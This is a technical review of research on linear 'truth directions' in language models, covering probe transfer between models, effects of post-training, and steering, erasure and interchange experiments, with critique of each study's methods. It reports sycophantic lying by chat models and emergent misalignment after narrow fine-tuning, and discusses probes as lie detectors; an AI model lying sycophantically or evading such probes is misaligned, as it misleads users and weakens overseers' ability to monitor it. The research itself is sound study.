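This explanation is harder to rule out because Vicidomini chose the signs of the axes within each model to make them agree with one another as far as possible, without using the truth labels. The comparison therefore does not depend on which end of each axis is "true". A direct control would use pairs of false sentences, such as one giving a French speaker's mother tongue as English and one giving it as German. If the axes from these pairs had the same arrangement, truth would not be needed to explain it.

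Vicidomini also tested whether the agreement comes from distillation, in which developers train a model partly on the outputs of a larger one. Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B were distilled, while OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B were not. Vicidomini predicted in advance that distillation explained the shared arrangement, so the two undistilled models would show lower agreement. Instead, TinyLlama had the fifth-highest average agreement with the other models (0.817) and OLMo the seventh (0.804), both above the three distilled models (0.761 to 0.789). These differences are small, but they are the opposite of what Vicidomini predicted. Similar training text seems a likelier common cause, though the study doesn't test it.

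### Moving a probe to another model

Cho and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. A probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium's activations, compared with 0.68 for GPT-2-Medium's own probe under the same procedure. The AUROC was 0.50 in the reverse direction and 0.44 to 0.48 between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B. They conclude that models share the form of the representation, a shift between two averages in a few dimensions, but not the parameters of any probe.

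These numbers are difficult to interpret. Cho and colleagues used a "common-dimension projection" for the pair from different families, but don't explain how it works. If they reduced each model's activations separately, there would be no reason for their coordinates to match, and we would expect a score near chance even if the representations were identical. The 0.59 is also weak evidence of partial transfer. A random direction seldom has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so a probe pointing in an arbitrary direction might produce any of these scores. Scoring a few hundred random directions on the same activations would show how unusual 0.59 is.

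A fairer test learns a map first. In the orthogonal Procrustes method, a researcher runs the same texts through both models and puts the centred activations into matrices X_A and X_B, with one row per text. If the widths match, the method finds the rotation Q that minimises

‖X_A Q − X_B‖².

The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of X_AᵀX_B. A probe w from model A then becomes Qᵀw in model B, without using truth labels at any step.

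*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) applies this method to Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using probes that give attention heads a truth score. The scores from Vicuna's probes had a correlation of 0.10 with Mistral's own scores without the map and 0.31 with it, which was still lower than the correlation between models of the same family. This suggests that the two models have something in common that is harder to detect without the map, but not enough for one model's probes to replace the other's.

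The best layer varies between models, so *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns both which layers correspond and how to translate between them. It then uses this alignment to apply one model's hallucination probe to another model.

A map that fits well overall can still lose the truth signal. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) tested maps learned from unlabelled, neutral text and concluded that better alignment does not mean better probe transfer. One likely reason is that methods such as Procrustes mainly fit the directions with the most variance. On some tasks truth accounts for only about 1% of the variance, so a map could reproduce the other 99% and still discard truth. Neutral text may also vary little in truthfulness, so it would contain few examples from which to learn the truth direction.

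*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) compares different models' directions for various behaviours by converting them into coordinates based on anchors common to all the models. Directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models matched closely, but those from some other families did not.

### Different versions of the same model

A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, so their coordinates still correspond, and a probe trained on one can be used on the other without mapping between their activations. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests this on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing the base model with two versions further trained to follow instructions. The models' truth directions had high cosine similarity, and on six datasets the base model's probe was about as accurate on the two trained versions as their own probes were.

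Other kinds of fine-tuning can change the direction more. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* examines a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The misaligned model's truth direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with the original model's. Fine-tuning models to adopt a persona did not rotate the direction by a comparable amount.

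The effect of instruction tuning also varies between model families. In Vicidomini's comparison, the agreement between the arrangements of the base and instruct versions was 0.983 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.882 for Gemma-2-2B. The instruct version of Gemma had the lowest average agreement with the other models, at 0.670.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested them on their dataset of sycophantic lies. For two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.74 in both base versions but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. A test on simple facts would miss this difference. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

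This is compatible with a stable factual direction, because the training could have changed only how the model represents sycophantic replies. Ying and colleagues trained a separate probe for each version, so we can't tell from their scores whether the direction or the representation of the replies changed. Applying the base model's factual probe to the chat model's sycophantic lies would help distinguish the two. A score near 0.74 would suggest that the newly fitted direction had changed, while one near 0.6 would suggest that the representation of the replies had.

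The size of the effect also depends on how the probe is fitted. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap between base and chat versions appeared only when the penalty on the probe's weights rose from 0.0001 to 1.

None of these comparisons includes a model near the level of the leading models of late 2026. The shared arrangement is known only in models below 4 billion parameters. The largest model tested for consistency under negation has 70 billion, and only one family was tested above 7 billion. The negation results suggest that more capable models may have more consistent truth directions. But developers also give leading models extensive further training, and in the Llama models such training made factual probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies.

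## Whether models use these directions

A probe can work as a detector even if the model does not use the information the probe reads. The claim that the model uses a truth direction is stronger and needs different evidence. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, both higher for true statements than for false ones, and later layers respond only to the first. A probe could classify statements well from the second coordinate, but changing that coordinate would not affect the model's output.

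*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a worse mismatch between detection and control. The mean difference between a model's activations for invented and real entities separated the two perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but steering along it made the model refuse fewer questions and fabricate more answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) also reports a stable, readable direction that does not by itself flip the model's final answer.

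### What each intervention can show

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. If this changes the output more than a random direction of the same length does, later layers respond to the direction. The model still might not rely on the direction in ordinary use, because the added vector may be much larger than any natural difference in activations between true and false statements. Steering can also raise or lower the probability of many tokens at once, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare the change for correct tokens with the change for random ones.

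Erasure removes a direction from the activations. If the model continues from the altered activations and its answers get worse, it was relying on something in the removed part. Many researchers instead train a new probe on the altered activations, which tests whether a probe can still separate true from false statements, not whether the model uses the removed direction.

An interchange intervention copies part of an activation from one input into the model's run on another. The copied values come from a real input, so their size is realistic, but their combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

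### Patching and steering in 2023

Marks and Tegmark first copied whole activations between prompts. They gave LLaMA-2 models two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one at a time, and measured how much more probable "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE". In the 13B model, copying activations had a large effect at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark thought the activations at the end of the statement were the most likely to represent its truth. In the 70B model, the same pattern appeared for cities but not for Spanish translations.

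They then shifted those activations along directions from their probes and tested the effect on Spanish translations. The table shows how far the shift moved the model's answers for false statements towards its answers for true ones. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones.

| Data used to find the direction | δ, 13B | Logistic regression, 13B | δ, 70B | Logistic regression, 70B |
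|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Both number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The directions learned from number comparisons and cities also worked on Spanish vocabulary, so their effect is not tied to one topic. Across shifts from false to true and from true to false, the mean difference δ beat logistic regression in 14 of the 16 comparisons that used true and false statements for training.

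The scaling of the shifts may exaggerate this advantage. Marks and Tegmark made each shift just long enough to move the average false statement to the score of the average true one on that direction's own probe. For a direction w, this length is

wᵀδ / ‖w‖ = ‖δ‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between w and δ. A logistic regression direction 60 degrees from δ therefore gets a shift half as long. If the model responded only to movement along δ, that shift would have a quarter of the effect.

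The last row of the table is a bigger problem for the claim that the model uses truth. A direction that separates likely from unlikely text worked almost as well as some of the truth directions, although it classifies truth poorly on many datasets. In the Spanish translations, true statements also tend to be more likely, so a shift could work by making a statement seem more likely rather than true. Repeating the experiment on the negated translations, where truth and likelihood diverge, would distinguish the two explanations.

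In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered attention heads in LLaMA-7B while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. They trained a linear probe on the output of every head, and the best one classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main experiments, and shifted each head's output along a truth direction at every token the model generated. The table compares different directions, with the steering strength tuned separately for each.

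| Direction | Truthful answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Random | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 34.7% | 26.2% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Mean difference | 45.1% | 28.8% |

The mean difference again did best. Li and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each direction, so scaling can't fully explain its advantage. Replies such as "I have no comment" count as truthful, and stronger steering produced more of them. At this strength they explain little of the gain, since the share of informative answers fell only from about 97% to 94%. But steering improved the answers the model wrote much more than its ranking of supplied answers. The same directions also raised accuracy on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

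Li and colleagues also trained a second probe, perpendicular to the first, on the best head. It did better than chance, so they concluded that truth lies in a subspace rather than along a single direction. This doesn't follow, because the second probe may only be detecting the part of δ that the first did not capture, as in repeated removal.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search looks for the part of an activation that carries a chosen property. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it. Applied to truth, it works as follows:

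1. Run the model on a correct and an incorrect example and save their activations. Call the one to be altered h_b and the one that supplies the new values h_s.
2. Choose k, and start with a d × k matrix R whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
3. Replace h_b with h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b). This swaps in the other example's values along the k columns and leaves everything else unchanged.
4. Let the model continue from the altered activation, and check whether its answer changes as it should if only correctness had changed.
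5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make this happen more often, without changing the model.
6. Measure the success rate on new pairs.
7. Repeat for other values of k.

For example, suppose k = 1 and R is the single column (1, 0). If h_b = (−1, 3) and h_s = (1, 0), the altered activation is (1, 3). Its first coordinate comes from h_s and its second from h_b.

In the full method, R is the first k columns of a d × d rotation, but *MIB* (2025) learns only those k columns. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that trying every k for a 1,024-dimensional representation would in principle take 1,024 separate runs, and proposes learning the size of the subspace instead.

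The sweep helps determine the rank because k limits how much passes from one example to the other. If swapping two dimensions changes the model's answers as reliably as swapping the whole activation, two dimensions are enough to produce the effect at that layer. Suppose the model's answer depends on the first coordinate for statements about cities and on the second for statements about chemistry. Swapping along (1, 1) moves an activation only halfway along the coordinate that matters, so the swap needs k = 2. Steering would not reveal this, because a strong enough push along (1, 1) changes the answers on both topics. Neither would erasure followed by a new linear probe, because removing δ makes the new probe fail at any rank.

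*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a successful swap can be misleading, because it can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose a network with input x has three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so the input affects the output only through h₃. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 between inputs x and x′ adds (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂. The output becomes x + (x′ − x) = x′, the same as if the swap had used h₃. The paper proposes removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, here h₁, and repeating the swap. This leaves only h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

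Testing on new pairs is also essential, because R has many parameters to fit. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of the method to look for the carried digit in addition problems. The learned subspaces had more than 2,100 dimensions, about half of the activation's total, but swapping them produced the intended answer in only 1.6% of held-out cases for one model and 12.5% for another.

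### Steering, erasure and interchange in one study

Cho and colleagues applied all three kinds of intervention to TruthfulQA. For steering, they used 200 questions to find a direction, then added it at every token while the model answered the other 617. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 61% with the strongest push towards "incorrect", 56% with no push and 52% with the strongest push towards "correct". The table shows the fall in the error rate between the two extremes, in percentage points. A negative number means the error rate rose.

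| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

With 617 answers at each extreme, the standard error of each difference is almost 3 points if the two sets of answers are independent. Three of the six effects are clearly larger than that, and all six have the expected sign. But in Gemma-2-2B, the control directions changed the error rate at least as much as the correctness direction did.

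Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference correct answers than with the incorrect ones. Correct answers in TruthfulQA are often denials, so a direction that only made the model use more negation could lower the measured error rate. Having people mark a sample of the answers would show how large this effect is.

In the erasure test, the researchers removed one direction from the stored activations of five models and trained new probes on the result. The new probes' AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.51, which is about chance. The researchers conclude that the subspace is necessary for detection and rightly add that this result doesn't limit the subspace's rank. The result also doesn't show that the models need the direction to answer correctly, because the researchers never ran the models on the altered activations.

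They therefore base their claim about causal rank entirely on distributed alignment search, with k from 1 to 32.

| Model | AUROC at k = 1 | Highest AUROC | AUROC at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (k = 5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (k = 1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (k = 3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (k = 3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (k = 3) | 0.894 |

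Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. But they used stored activations here too, and trained R so that a swap would flip the prediction of a classifier, not the answer of the language model. If the classifier is linear, like their other probes, one dimension is always enough. Let R be the single column w/‖w‖. The altered activation's score is then

wᵀh_b + wᵀ(h_s − h_b) = wᵀh_s,

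which is exactly the other example's score. The small gains beyond k = 1, none larger than 0.011, are therefore more likely to reflect how well the procedure estimates directions than how many dimensions the model uses. To measure causal rank, they would need to put the swapped activations back into the language model and count how often its own answers change.

### Sets of steering directions

Yu and colleagues did test the models' own answers. They asked Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They then searched for sets of one to five perpendicular directions, using three criteria:

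- adding a direction should change "No" to "Yes" for false statements;
- removing it should change "Yes" to "No" for true ones;
- removing it should barely change the model's replies to unrelated instructions.

A cone contains every combination of a set of directions with non-negative weights. To test a cone, Yu and colleagues drew 64 random combinations and removed each from the activations at every layer and token. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers that became untruthful.

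| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

They conclude that the larger models have a cone of at least five dimensions that controls truthful behaviour. The interventions clearly work, but a model that uses only one direction could also pass these tests. Suppose a model answers "Yes" whenever h₁ + h₂ is greater than 10, and that true statements lie at (5.5, 5.5) and false ones at (4.5, 4.5). Setting either coordinate of a true statement to zero lowers the total to 5.5 and changes the answer to "No". Adding 2 to either coordinate of a false statement raises the total to 11 and changes the answer to "Yes". Any combination of the two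 directions with non-negative weights and the same length also works, even though the answer depends only on position along (1, 1). The same construction works with five directions, so the number of directions that can change an answer can be larger than the number of dimensions the model uses to produce it.

It is also unclear whether these directions represent truth or agreement. "Yes" was always the right answer to a true statement, so a direction for answering "Yes" would meet the first two criteria. When Yu and colleagues allowed any output, the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein", which suggests that the directions affect more than two particular English words but doesn't distinguish truth from agreement. Asking "Is this statement false?" would distinguish them, because pushing the model to treat the statement as true should then produce "No".

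### Whether general directions can steer

Ying and colleagues compared general truth directions with domain-specific ones, which their erasure procedure had extracted from several kinds of statement and lie. They added a multiple of each direction to the output of the feed-forward step at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

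log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻).

Most domain-specific directions increased this difference, with an average change of +0.05 across all of them, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to a 5% rise and a 7% fall in the ratio of the two probabilities. Both were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (+0.10 and −0.11) and minimal when it favoured the wrong one, so steering did little to correct mistakes. The directions that increased the difference did so mainly by making the wrong answer less probable, while the general direction made both answers more probable but raised the wrong one more.

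Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions are useful for monitoring but not for steering, because a general direction may be only a sum of domain-specific directions, and only the domain-specific directions influence the output.

That could explain why the general direction has a weak effect, but it doesn't easily explain a harmful one. For a small push, the effect of a sum of directions is roughly the sum of their separate effects, so the general direction should make answers worse only if at least one of its components does.

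The sycophancy data are an obvious candidate. Ying and colleagues fitted the general direction to those data along with factual statements, and acknowledge that it mixes the two. They also found that the direction specific to sycophancy hurt performance even more than the general one. This evidence is only circumstantial. Their procedure removes the general directions before looking for specific ones, so the sycophancy direction they tested is perpendicular to the general direction and can't be one of its components.

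Earlier experiments also suggest that general directions can sometimes steer a model. Marks and Tegmark changed judgements about Spanish words using a direction from number comparisons, and Li and colleagues slightly improved accuracy on other question sets using directions from TruthfulQA. Those directions came from narrower data than Ying and colleagues' general direction, and none of that data was designed to capture sycophancy. The comparison is imperfect because Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model would label a statement "TRUE", not whether it would recall an answer.

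Mixing in sycophancy data is therefore the better explanation so far, but Ying and colleagues report no test of it. They could refit the general direction on factual statements alone and repeat the experiment. A positive effect would suggest that the sycophancy data was the cause, while a negative one would support their distinction between monitoring and steering. They would also need random directions of the same length as a control, because these might produce effects as large as 0.05 and 0.07.
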